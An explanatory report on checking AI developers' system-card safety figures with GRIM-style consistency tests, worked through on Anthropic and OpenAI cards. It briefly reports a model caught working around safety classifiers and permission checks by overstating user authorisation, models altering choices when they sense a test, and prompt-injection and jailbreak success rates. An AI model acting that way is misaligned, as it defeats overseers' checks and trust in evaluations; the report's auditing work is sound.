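# Can Outsiders Detect Errors or Inflation in AI Developers' Reported Safety Evaluation Numbers?

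## What developers report and what a reader can check

A system card is the document in which an AI developer describes a new model at release and reports its test results, including those from safety tests. Some developers call it a model card or a safety card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for writing these documents, treats all three as the same kind. Companies cite the results to support claims about a model's risk, so the numbers matter outside the company too.

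The company that builds and sells a model usually also chooses the tests, runs them, grades the answers and reports the results. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, warns that developers have a vested interest in good results, and that even technically rigorous tests can mislead when a company reports them selectively. An outsider who suspects that a number is wrong or inflated normally has only the published figure and some description of the test to work from.

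Readers have plenty of material to work from. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent, alignment, welfare and general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers ran some of the others.

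### From a prompt to a percentage

In an invented refusal test, a developer writes 200 prompts, each asking for help with something harmful, such as forging a prescription. Each prompt is an item, the general word for one question, prompt or task in a test. A program sends the items to the model and stores the answers. A grader, which can be a person, a simple program or another AI model with written instructions, then decides whether each answer is a refusal. If the grader marks 188 answers as refusals, the developer divides 188 by 200 and prints 94% in the card. The denominator, 200, is the number of scored attempts.

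The division is the easy part. Most of the room for disagreement lies in what happened before it.

A refusal rate depends partly on how the grader treats mixed answers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many answers of this kind as failures, even where the model was discouraging drug use. If six of the twelve failures in the invented test were mixed answers, a more lenient grader would count 194 refusals, and the card would show 97% instead of 94%. The rate also depends on which answers the developer counts. If a software fault cut off four of the other six failures, a developer who left them out would divide the original 188 refusals by 196 and get 95.9%.

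A reported result also depends on the test setup, which includes the prompts, tools, sampling settings, computing budget and software the developer uses to run the test. On harmful requests in seven languages, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 when testers reach the model directly through its programming interface. The rate is 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where the model also receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the company). The failure rate is therefore about eleven times as high through the programming interface as on claude.ai (5.33% against 0.47%).

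"The same model" can also mean different things, because developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during and after training, and test variants with some or all of the safeguards removed. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Safeguards alone can change a result completely. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes tests on variants of an OpenAI model that shared one underlying checkpoint. With the outer safety filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the test.

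Models answer with some randomness, so a developer may give the model the whole test several times. Each complete pass is called a run. If five runs of the invented test give 187, 188, 189, 190 and 191 refusals, the average is 189 out of 200, or 94.5%. That figure summarizes 1,000 answers and 1,000 grades. The record of every item, answer and grade is called the item-level data, and readers of a system card usually don't get it.

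### The main kinds of number

A refusal rate can measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which is called the over-refusal rate. Improving one can worsen the other, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but as badly as possible on over-refusal. Anthropic reports both rates, using harmful and harmless prompts from the same 16 policy areas.

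An attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards succeed. Developers often report its complement, the share of attempts that fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "defender success rate" against indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) of 99.79%, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give different impressions of how much the model improved.

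It also matters whether the percentage refers to one attempt or to many. In some of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of *n* attacks. If a model has a 0.99 probability of withstanding each attack, and the attacks are independent, which real ones often aren't, its chance of withstanding all of them is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 90% for ten attacks and 37% for a hundred. A reader who mistakes a per-attempt figure for an all-attempts figure can therefore greatly overestimate how well the model resists repeated attacks.

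Rates of deceptive behaviour are harder to pin down, because somebody first has to decide what counts as deception. OpenAI tests for it in staged situations. The contents list of the Astra card includes "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes "Blocker Deception". Other rates of misbehaviour come from watching a model at work. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still mean nearly a hundred cases in a million completions, and it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

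Some reported percentages depend on where the developer sets a cut-off on a scoring scale. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticized one such figure from the card for the later Mythos 5.2. An AI judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Anthropic then reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. A cut-off of 5 or 7 could have produced a very different percentage from the same transcripts. cheema argues that it is unclear how common this awareness was, because the card's wording is confusing and its results are incomplete.

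Dangerous-capability scores measure how well a model performs harmful tasks, such as helping to make a weapon. The developer compares the results with a threshold, which is often a description in words. The developer then has to judge whether the model meets that description, using the scores as evidence but without a formula. Anthropic's "CB-1" level means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. "CB-2" means that it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

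Any of these figures may be an average over several runs. In an automated test of how well its models resist requests for hacking help, Anthropic chose eight runs per model. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it also hides how much the results varied. For example, eight runs at 94% have the same average as four at 88% and four at 100%.

Which way a developer would want a number to err depends on the test.

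| Kind of number | What it counts | Flattering direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests that the model declines | High |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that the model declines | Low |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that get past the safeguards | Low |
| Deception rate | Cases in which the model misleads someone | Low |
| Dangerous-capability score | Hazardous tasks that the model can do | Low |
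| General capability score | Useful tasks that the model can do | High |

The dangerous-capability row is easy to misread because weak performance there is good news for the developer. For example, a model might know the answers to 140 of 200 questions on hazardous biology but refuse to answer 60 of those 140. If the grader marks refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 40% instead of 70%. It looks less capable, but anyone who finds a jailbreak can still get the knowledge it withheld. McCaslin and colleagues list this among the known reporting problems, noting that a company that publishes results only for the version with safeguards can make a model appear less dangerous than it might prove after release. A setup that encourages refusals therefore improves the numbers in two sections of the same card.

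### Four things that can be wrong

When something in a system card looks odd, it helps to distinguish four possibilities, though people tend to call it an error or a lie.

The most mundane kind of error is a slip in typing or calculation, such as entering 95.4% for 94.5% or putting a correct figure under the wrong model's name. Developers have corrected such errors after publication. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers that AI research agents wrote, notes that a misattributed number does exist somewhere in the experimental output, so checking only whether the value is there will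 miss the error.

An inconsistency is a set of reported numbers that cannot all be true under the stated method. Suppose the text of the invented card gives an overall refusal rate of 94.5%, while a table splits the 200 prompts into four groups of 50, with rates of 93%, 94%, 94% and 95%. Equal groups with those rates average 94.0%, not 94.5%. The reader doesn't yet know why the figures disagree. Somebody may have mistyped a digit, the table may come from an earlier snapshot, the developer may have dropped a few items from one calculation and kept them in the other, or somebody may have raised the headline figure on purpose.

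Inflation is reporting that makes a model look safer or better than a fair run of the same test would, with or without intent. The best of the five invented runs gave 191 refusals, or 95.5%. A developer who reports only that run inflates the result by a percentage point, yet the numbers in the card remain consistent with each other. If a team checks each disappointing score for bugs but accepts each pleasing one, the errors it misses will mostly make the model look better. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies that tried several variants of a model to suit a benchmark, or compared their own results with rivals' outdated scores. Those cases come from tests of general ability, and they say only that similar concerns might arise with safety tests. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars.

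The last possibility is that the number is correct but does not support the claim based on it. The 94.5% may be accurate, and the developer may then write that the model "resists misuse". But the test consisted of 200 blunt requests, each made once, with no persistent attackers, long conversations or disguised requests. Developers sometimes decline to draw such conclusions themselves. In a test of running influence campaigns, a Mythos 5.1 variant without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. That judgement may well be right, but it favours the developer, and recalculating the score could not settle whether it is right.

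These possibilities overlap. An error can make the model look better or worse than it is. Readers can see an inconsistency in a published report, but errors and inflation happen inside the company, and either can occur without producing a visible contradiction. Checking the arithmetic is a good way to catch contradictions, but it is much less useful for detecting a careful selection of true results and hardly helps in detecting a bad inference.

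### Borrowing from the checking of scientific papers

Scientists have long been in the outsider's position, because many papers are published without their data. Psychologists began to recompute published results from other figures in the same paper. *Beyond fabrication* recounts that in 2016 a program called statcheck did this for roughly 250,000 p-values (a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The GRIM test, which followed in 2017, checks whether a reported average can come from whole-number counts.

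*An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025) is a short, free book that collects these methods. Forensic metascience is the practice of checking whether the numbers, images and wording in a scientific paper are consistent with one another. The techniques range from checking that percentages add up to 100 to SPRITE, which reconstructs datasets that could have produced a published average and spread. In announcing the book, Heathers (2025) named journalists, ethics committees and research integrity officers among its intended users.

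Heathers says the analysis is "designed to modify trust by evaluating research consistency", not to find fraud, though it sometimes does and those cases get the most attention. Motulsky, in *Book Review*, likewise stresses that an inconsistency does not automatically prove misconduct. The same aim is sensible for system cards. A reader who finds that two refusal rates cannot both be right has reason to rely on them less until the developer explains, whether the cause was a mistake or dishonesty. Consistency is weaker evidence that the rates are right, since invented numbers can be made to add up.

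*TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of fabricated tables in AI-written papers, calls these methods powerful when their assumptions hold. GRIM, for instance, needs a denominator, and Anthropic's tables of harmless response rates give percentages and margins of error but not the number of prompts.

Searches of the web and preprint archives up to early December 2026 found no published study that systematically applies these checks to system cards. This finding is provisional, because the searches could easily have missed an unpublished audit or one under another name.

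Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on the Hugging Face platform and 24 reports from the HELM benchmarking project. It found only 26.3% of the safety claims well supported, compared with 38.1% of all claims. The study assessed whether claims come with evidence, so the numbers in a well-supported claim could still contradict each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has re-tested models on a science test and compared its results with developers' scores. The Norwegian research institute Simula closely reviewed a single card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and found that some headline results depend on internal methods or configurations that outsiders cannot use.

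The closest match, from ordinary machine learning, is *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023). It offers numerical tests of whether a paper's reported scores are consistent with the experiment it describes, for systems that sort cases into two classes. A grader that sorts answers into "refused" and "complied" produces similar counts, so the approach should also work for a refusal test, provided the developer states how many prompts it used.

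## Can the reported percentage exist?

Suppose ten patients fill in a symptom checklist, each patient's answers add up to a whole number, and a paper reports their average total as 56.47. A reader can tell that this average is impossible without seeing the patients' records, because ten whole numbers have a whole-number sum, and dividing that sum by ten leaves at most one decimal place. The nearest possible averages are 56.4 and 56.5. The example comes from *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary on how people use and misuse this kind of check.

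GRIM is short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The test also applies to system cards because a percentage is an average. If each refusal counts as 1 and each failure to refuse counts as 0, the refusal rate is the average multiplied by 100.

### Looking for a whole number

The invented refusal test, with 200 prompts and one graded answer to each, could not produce a reported refusal rate of 94.7%. If the developer rounded to one decimal place, the exact rate would be at least 94.65% and less than 94.75%. Multiplying those limits by 200 gives at least 189.3 and less than 189.5 refusals, a range that contains no whole number. The card would show 94.5% for 189 refusals and 95.0% for 190.

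The same steps work for any percentage. Let P be the printed percentage, D the number of decimal places, N the denominator and c the unknown count. Rounding can move a figure by up to half a unit in the last printed place, which is h = 0.5 / 10^D. The count must then satisfy

N × (P − h) / 100 ≤ c < N × (P + h) / 100

If a whole number c fits, the percentage passes. If none does, the percentage, the denominator and the stated method can't all be right.

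A quicker way is to multiply the percentage by N, divide the whole numbers on either side of the result by N, and see whether either answer rounds to the printed figure.

### What the test found in psychology

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the test in *The GRIM Test* (2017). They examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained more than one.

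Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine data sets. All nine confirmed that the test had pointed to at least one real reporting error, and some of the articles needed extensive corrections. The nine aren't a random sample, because they came from researchers who were willing to share their data.

GRIM later helped expose many impossible averages in papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about how much people eat at a pizza buffet. When critics analysed the raw data, they found that the researchers had often misstated the sample sizes and had miscalculated some values. An average that looks impossible can therefore be correct but printed beside the wrong sample size, which matters a good deal for system cards.

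### When the test can catch an error

For N prompts and a percentage reported to D decimal places, the range of possible counts has a width of N / (100 × 10^D). With 200 prompts and one decimal place, the width is 0.2, so most ranges contain no whole number. The range widens as N grows, and once its width reaches 1, it always contains a whole number and every percentage passes. The test can catch errors only when N is below 100 × 10^D.

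This check weakens quickly as the number of runs grows. If the developer averages a score over k complete runs, the denominator is k × N. A score of 94.7% is impossible for one run of the 200 prompts, but five runs produce 1,000 answers, and 947 refusals out of 1,000 is exactly 94.7%.

| Decimal places printed | Scored attempts must number fewer than | Items, if the score averages five runs |
|---|---|---|
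| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Even below these limits, a wrong figure can match a possible value by chance. A test with 198 items has 199 possible counts, from 0 to 198. A card that reports one decimal place could show 1,001 percentages, from 0.0 to 100.0. A percentage chosen at random from these would therefore have about a one-in-five chance of passing. If the developer averaged five runs, that chance would rise to 99%.

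Real errors aren't random, though. In the invented test, typing 95.4% for 94.5% produces an impossible value, because 95.4% of 200 is 190.8. Printing another model's score on the same 200 prompts produces a possible one, since that score also came from a whole number of refusals. The check can't detect a lenient grader either, because the strict 94% and the lenient 97% are both possible. Someone making up a result could pass the check by picking a whole number of refusals and dividing by 200. A reader can therefore learn much more from a failed check than from a passed one.

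### Eight BrowseComp scores

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. On March 6 it corrected several scores in both models' system cards and listed the corrections in a changelog at the front of each. These corrections make a good worked example because Anthropic gives the old score, the new score and the number of answers behind the change.

The scores come from BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds hard-to-locate facts on the web. It measures general ability, not safety. Anthropic had improved its system for detecting answers that a model reached in an unintended way, and it flagged cases the old system had missed. For each model's best single-agent score, Anthropic marked the flagged answers as wrong. For the version in which one agent assigns work to several others, it blocked the leaks, reran the flagged questions and kept the answers that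 were still right.

The test first requires N, the number of questions in the benchmark. Anthropic gives the size of BrowseComp as 1,266 questions, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), an academic paper that cut the benchmark to 120 questions, gives the same number for the full set. The changelogs print percentages to two decimal places, so the test can rule out some percentages whenever N is below 10,000. With 1,266 questions, only about one in eight arbitrary percentages would pass.

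All eight scores pass. The table shows the whole-number count that matches each one.

| Model and setup | Old score | New score | Answers lost, from the scores | Answers lost, from Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% (1,063) | 83.73% (1,060) | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% (1,099) | 86.57% (1,096) | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% (946) | 74.01% (937) | 9 | 9 |
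| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% (1,046) | 82.07% (1,039) | 7 | 6 |

Three of the four corrections match Anthropic's description exactly. For example, the new system flagged 11 answers from Opus 4.6 with several agents, and 8 were still correct after the second attempt, so the corrected score should be three answers lower, which it is.

The last row is off by one answer. Anthropic writes that the system flagged 11 of Sonnet 4.6's answers and that 5 of them stayed correct. Losing the other six would lower the number of correct answers from 1,046 to 1,040 and the score to 82.15%. The card reports 82.07%, which corresponds to 1,039 correct answers.

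The discrepancy may come from a typo (5 instead of 4), another answer that changed during the correction but wasn't mentioned, or a slight error in the old score. It can't be explained by some of the flagged answers having already counted as wrong, because the model would then have lost fewer than six answers, not more. GRIM can't show which of the remaining explanations is right, since 1,039 and 1,040 are both whole numbers and both scores can exist. It only converts the percentages back into counts that a reader can compare with the text.

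The discrepancy is one question in 1,266, or 0.08 percentage points, which is too small to matter. The printed score is lower than the one the description implies, so if Anthropic made a mistake, it may have made its own model look very slightly worse.

All of this assumes that the denominator is 1,266 and that each score comes from a single run. The reported scores support both assumptions. The old single-agent score of 74.72% could not occur with 1,265 or 1,267 questions. The Sonnet 4.6 card also contains two more BrowseComp scores, from attempts with tighter limits on how much text the model could generate. These scores, 64.69% and 69.67%, match 819 and 882 correct answers. If the scores were averages over two runs, about half of them would fall halfway between two whole-question scores, but none of the ten does.

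The extra decimal place made the check possible. In the body of the original Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic rounded the several-agent score to 86.8%. With 1,266 questions, every percentage with one decimal place matches some whole number of correct answers, so testing 86.8% would have revealed nothing.

### Corrections that the test could not have caught

Anthropic also changed a score on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, from 70.7% to 70.6% on February 10. Comparing the two versions of the card shows that the score belonged to Opus 4.5, an older model that Anthropic had included for comparison.

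If Anthropic used the full benchmark, a reader could not have used GRIM to spot the error in the original. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *MMMU-Pro* that the benchmark has 1,730 questions, each in two formats. That makes 3,460 items, which is already more than three times the limit for one decimal place. Anthropic averaged the two formats and ran each five times, so the score would summarize 17,300 graded answers. There are 17 different counts of correct answers that round to 70.7% and another 17 that round to 70.6%, so both the wrong score and the right one are possible, and the correction could reflect a difference of anything from one answer to 33. GRIM could have detected an impossible score only if Anthropic had printed at least three decimal places.

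Readers can sometimes learn more from a change between two scores than from either score alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. Neither score can be checked alone, because 2,500 questions is above the limit of 1,000. But only 1,327 or 1,328 correct answers would round to 53.1%, and subtracting three from either gives a score that rounds to 53.0%, so the correction is consistent with Anthropic's explanation.

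### Safety figures in the same two cards

Outsiders cannot run the test on many of the most prominent safety results because the prompt counts are missing. The sections on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) include counts more often, and the results there are mixed.

Some reported percentages are possible given the number of requests tested. Anthropic gave its models 150 malicious coding requests and reports that Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of them. That is 149 out of 150, which matches the accompanying text's statement that the model refused "all but one". Sonnet 4.5's 98.7% is 148 out of 150.

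Browser attacks give a stronger result. Anthropic planted malicious instructions in web pages across 389 scenarios and let an automated attacker make ten attempts in each. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 lists 16 rates for the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, covering four models with and without extra safeguards. All 16 correspond to a whole number of scenarios. Sonnet 4.6's 1.29%, for instance, is 5 out of 389, and Sonnet 4.5's 54.24% is 211. With 389 scenarios and rates given to two decimal places, fewer than one in 25 arbitrary percentages would match a whole number, so 16 matches out of 16 are very unlikely to be luck.

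The results are different for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts and 61 harmless or ambiguous ones ten times each, for 490 and 610 attempts. It tested each model with and without added protective instructions, which gives four figures per model. The later card for Sonnet 4.6 repeats the earlier models' figures, adds four, and refers to the same method. Of the 20 figures, 12 pass and 8 fail.

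| Model | Claude Code figures that pass | Claude Code figures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

Opus 4.6's refusal rate on malicious prompts without the added instructions is one of the percentages that fail this check. The card gives 83.20%, but 407 refusals out of 490 would be 83.06% and 408 would be 83.27%. With the added instructions, the model's rate of 99.59% matches 488 out of 490.

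The position of impossible values in a table can suggest their cause. A single one may well be a typo, but a cluster in one row or column suggests that the denominator is wrong for that part. Here every figure for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 passes, which is good evidence that 490 and 610 are the right denominators for those two models. All the failures are in the figures for the three newer models, so Anthropic probably ran, counted or averaged the later tests differently.

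The most likely explanation is that Anthropic left a few lost attempts out of the denominator. If Opus 4.6's test had lost two of its 490 attempts, 406 refusals out of the remaining 488 would give a rate that rounds to 83.20%. Anthropic says it did this in a different test, of questions in Indian languages, where it excluded a small fraction of responses as invalid.

But finding another denominator that fits is only weak evidence that it's the right one. At around 490 attempts, each alternative has about a one-in-twenty chance of fitting an arbitrary percentage, so somebody who tries ten will find at least one match about 40% of the time. The test is much better at ruling out the stated denominator than at identifying the correct one.

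### The case of 99.38%

In Anthropic's test of malicious computer use, the model controls a computer and receives harmful tasks such as spreading abusive content. Anthropic ran 112 tasks twice, once with extended thinking (extra reasoning before the answer) and once without, for 224 attempts per model. The two cards give refusal rates for five models. Opus 4.5's 88.39% is 198 out of 224, and Haiku 4.5's 77.68% is 174 out of 224, but no whole number of refusals out of 224 gives any of the other three rates.

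Opus 4.6's 88.34% could be 197 out of 223, which would mean that only one of the 224 attempts was lost. Sonnet 4.5's 86.08% is harder to explain. The largest denominator up to 224 that gives this percentage is 194, so 30 attempts would have had to be lost.

The Sonnet 4.6 card gives the model's refusal rate as 99.38%, and Anthropic writes that it refused "all but one malicious request". In 224 attempts, one failure would give 99.55% and two would give 99.11%, so no whole number of failures would give 99.38%.

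If the rate is a simple share of at most 224 attempts, it must come from exactly one failure, as stated in the text, and a denominator between 160 and 162. With no failures the rate would be 100%, and with two the denominator would have to be at least 320, which is more attempts than Anthropic ran. A denominator of 160 to 162 would mean that more than a quarter of the attempts are missing from the calculation.

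Somebody could have pasted the figure into the wrong table. 99.38% appears in two other places in the same card, as Sonnet 4.6's result on two different tests of harmful requests. The repetition could also be a coincidence, since there are fairly few possible scores so close to 100%.

How much this matters depends on which explanation is right. If it was a pasting error and the text is correct, the true rate is 99.55% and the card slightly understates it. If 63 attempts really dropped out, then in the worst case, where the model failed to refuse in all of them, the rate would be 160 out of 224, or about 71%. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, and lost attempts usually have ordinary technical causes. But readers have more reason to ask why a quarter of a safety test is missing than why a BrowseComp answer is.

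### How a correct number can fail

A failed GRIM test is evidence of an error only if the reader has understood how the developer computed the number. This is easy to get wrong, as the browser attack results show. Anthropic reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded as well as the share of scenarios. There are 389 scenarios with ten attempts in each, so the obvious denominator is 3,890, but 7 of the 16 rates in the Sonnet 4.6 card are impossible with that denominator.

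These percentages aren't errors, because Anthropic counts only the injections that the model "actually viewed". The earlier card for Opus 4.6 explains that a model may take a route through the website that never leads it to the planted text. The denominator therefore differs from model to model, and the cards don't give it. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 0.24% can't come from 3,890 attempts, but it could come from nine successes in 3,750 viewed injections. The Sonnet 4.6 card refers to the earlier card for the method, so somebody who read only the Sonnet card could have wrongly accused Anthropic of seven errors.

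Psychologists have argued publicly over a similar mistake. Wisman and Shrira published experiments suggesting that men can respond to the smell of a woman's sexual arousal. The samples were small and the effects looked large. A critic, Sakaluk, applied GRIM-style checks and found several averages that seemed impossible. According to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, the researchers replied that Sakaluk had treated each participant as giving one rating per odour. The reported score was a composite of two or three ratings, such as pleasantness and sexiness. The right denominator was therefore two or three times the number of participants, which made some of the "impossible" averages possible.

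If 20 people each give one whole-number rating, the average can't be 3.48, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. But if each person gives three ratings, there are 60 ratings, and a total of 209 gives 3.483, which rounds to 3.48. More averages also become possible when an AI grader scores each answer on three criteria and the developer averages all the scores.

Partial credit has a similar effect. If a grader can award half a point, the effective denominator doubles. Some scoring rules allow almost any fraction. Anthropic reports an F1 score of 92.5% for Opus 4.6 working with several agents on DeepSearchQA, a test with 900 prompts that ask for complete lists of answers. F1 balances how many of the model's answers are right against how many of the right answers it found, so a model that finds most of a list earns most of the credit. The reported figure fails GRIM, since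 832 out of 900 is 92.4% and 833 is 92.6%, but this isn't evidence of an error because the score isn't based on a count of correct prompts.

Weighting is harder to notice. A developer who runs each prompt ten times can pool all the attempts or average the rates for each prompt. The two methods give the same result when every prompt has the same number of attempts, but they can differ if even one attempt is missing. Suppose that in the Claude Code test one of the 49 malicious prompts had only nine usable attempts, of which the model refused six, and that the rates for the other 48 prompts added up to 40.1. Adding six-ninths and dividing by 49 gives 83.20%, the figure that pooling 490 attempts couldn't produce. Averaging by prompt would therefore need only one lost attempt to produce that figure, while pooling would need two.

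This explanation could account for six of the eight Claude Code failures. It is a reasonable guess, but the six matches are weak support for it because it would also fit about half of all arbitrary figures. The same kind of failure can occur when a developer averages results across languages or policy areas of different sizes, because each group then counts equally regardless of how many prompts it contains.

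The number of decimal places can also mislead. If a card prints "94%" for a test of 70 prompts, the developer may have rounded to a whole percentage, and 66 refusals (94.3%) would fit. If the developer's software dropped a trailing zero from 94.0%, no count would fit. A reader who can't tell which happened should assume the coarser rounding, which makes the check weaker but avoids a false accusation.

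Rounding rules differ too. One failure in 16 attempts is exactly 6.25%. Most people would round this to 6.3%, but some software rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit and gives 6.2%. A careful checker accepts both. Rounding doesn't explain the percentages that fail this check in the computer-use and Claude Code tests, because the nearest possible rate in each case differs from the printed one by more than any ordinary rounding rule could produce.

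Sometimes a reported figure narrowly misses a possible value. In a trial of relaxation exercises for cancer patients, 40 people in each group answered eight yes-or-no items about self-esteem, and the paper gave average totals of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest whole-number sums, 227 and 231, produce averages of exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Cutting off the last digit instead of rounding would give the printed figures, so the mismatch may be harmless. Commenters on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, called the values impossible. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values, but the near misses alone would have been weak evidence for a retraction.

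The commentary on GRIM recommends stating the assumptions together with the result. For Opus 4.6's computer-use score, the result would be that 88.34% is impossible if Anthropic scored all 224 attempts as either refused or not refused and weighted them equally. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the number of refusals and the number of attempts it scored.

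## Do the numbers in one report agree with one another?

GRIM checks whether a single percentage is possible given its denominator, and it can't detect errors once the denominator is large. But a system card usually gives several numbers about the same test, such as a margin of error, a breakdown by language or a second score. Each of these numbers limits what the others can be, often even when the test has tens of thousands of items.

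### What a margin of error reveals

With pass-or-fail data, the percentage determines the spread. Suppose a model refuses a share p of the requests. Counting refusals as 1 and failures as 0, as in the GRIM test, gives an average of p. Refusals lie 1 − p away from it and failures lie p away, so the average squared distance is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The square root of this is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary. For a refusal rate of 94%, it is 0.237. Statistics programs often multiply the standard deviation by the square root of N / (N − 1), which makes almost no difference in a large test.

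Heathers and Brown, who introduced GRIM, based another check on this relationship and called it DEBIT, short for descriptive binary test. An example in *DEBIT*, the guide to the scrutiny software package for such checks, has an average of 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.18 and a sample of 20. Twenty zeros and ones with that average have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the three numbers can't all be right.

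A margin of error allows a similar check. It starts from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If the items are independent of one another, the standard error of a percentage is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

For 94% of 200 prompts, this is 1.68 percentage points. Developers usually multiply the standard error by a constant z to get a margin: 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval and 1.645 for a 90% one. (A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.) A reader who knows the margin m can turn the formula round and solve for N:

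N = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

Suppose the invented card gives a refusal rate of 94%, with a 95% margin of ±1.5 points, for a test of 200 prompts. The formula gives an N of about 960, nearly five times the number of prompts. With 200 answers, the margin should be ±3.3 points. The developer probably ran the test five times and treated the 1,000 answers as independent, which would give a margin of ±1.47 points.

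That would be a mistake, though an understandable one. Asking the same 200 questions five times shows how much the model's answers vary, but it gives little evidence of how the model would handle a different 200 questions.

### When a mismatch is innocent

The simple formula assumes that every answer adds fresh information. Answers to the same prompt usually resemble one another, as do answers to prompts that share a topic, a template or a simulated website. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has k answers, and r is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

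√( 1 + (k − 1) × r )

In its test of malicious requests to Claude Code, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each and reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3%. If all 610 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be ±2.3 points. If the model always gave the same kind of answer to the same prompt, the repeat runs would add no information and the margin would be ±7.4. A correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt would give ±5.5. The card prints no margin for this test, and any of these could be correct. When a report does print a margin wider than the formula for independent answers gives, the developer may have properly accounted for this correlation.

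Developers can also use a different interval formula. The simple formula gives a symmetrical interval, which works badly near 0% and 100%. For 188 refusals out of 200, it gives a 95% interval from 90.7% to 97.3%, while the Wilson formula, a common alternative, gives 89.8% to 96.5%. Some developers calculate the interval by resampling their results thousands of times, which adds a little randomness to the last digit. Others print one standard error after the ± sign instead of a confidence interval. A reader should try each of these before deciding that a margin is wrong.

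Margins of error that are too narrow deserve more attention than margins that are too wide, because they have fewer innocent explanations. Clustering normally widens a margin, and so does averaging over groups of different sizes. When a margin is well below the simple one, the most common innocent explanation is a denominator larger than the text suggests.

### The margins in two of Anthropic's cards

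The safety table in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 suits this check because Anthropic gives both the margins and the number of prompts. The company generated 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 70,000 in all, with the bad intent partly disguised. It tested four models on them with extended thinking on and off. The table gives each model's rate in each setting and its overall rate based on 140,000 answers, which makes 12 rates, each with a margin.

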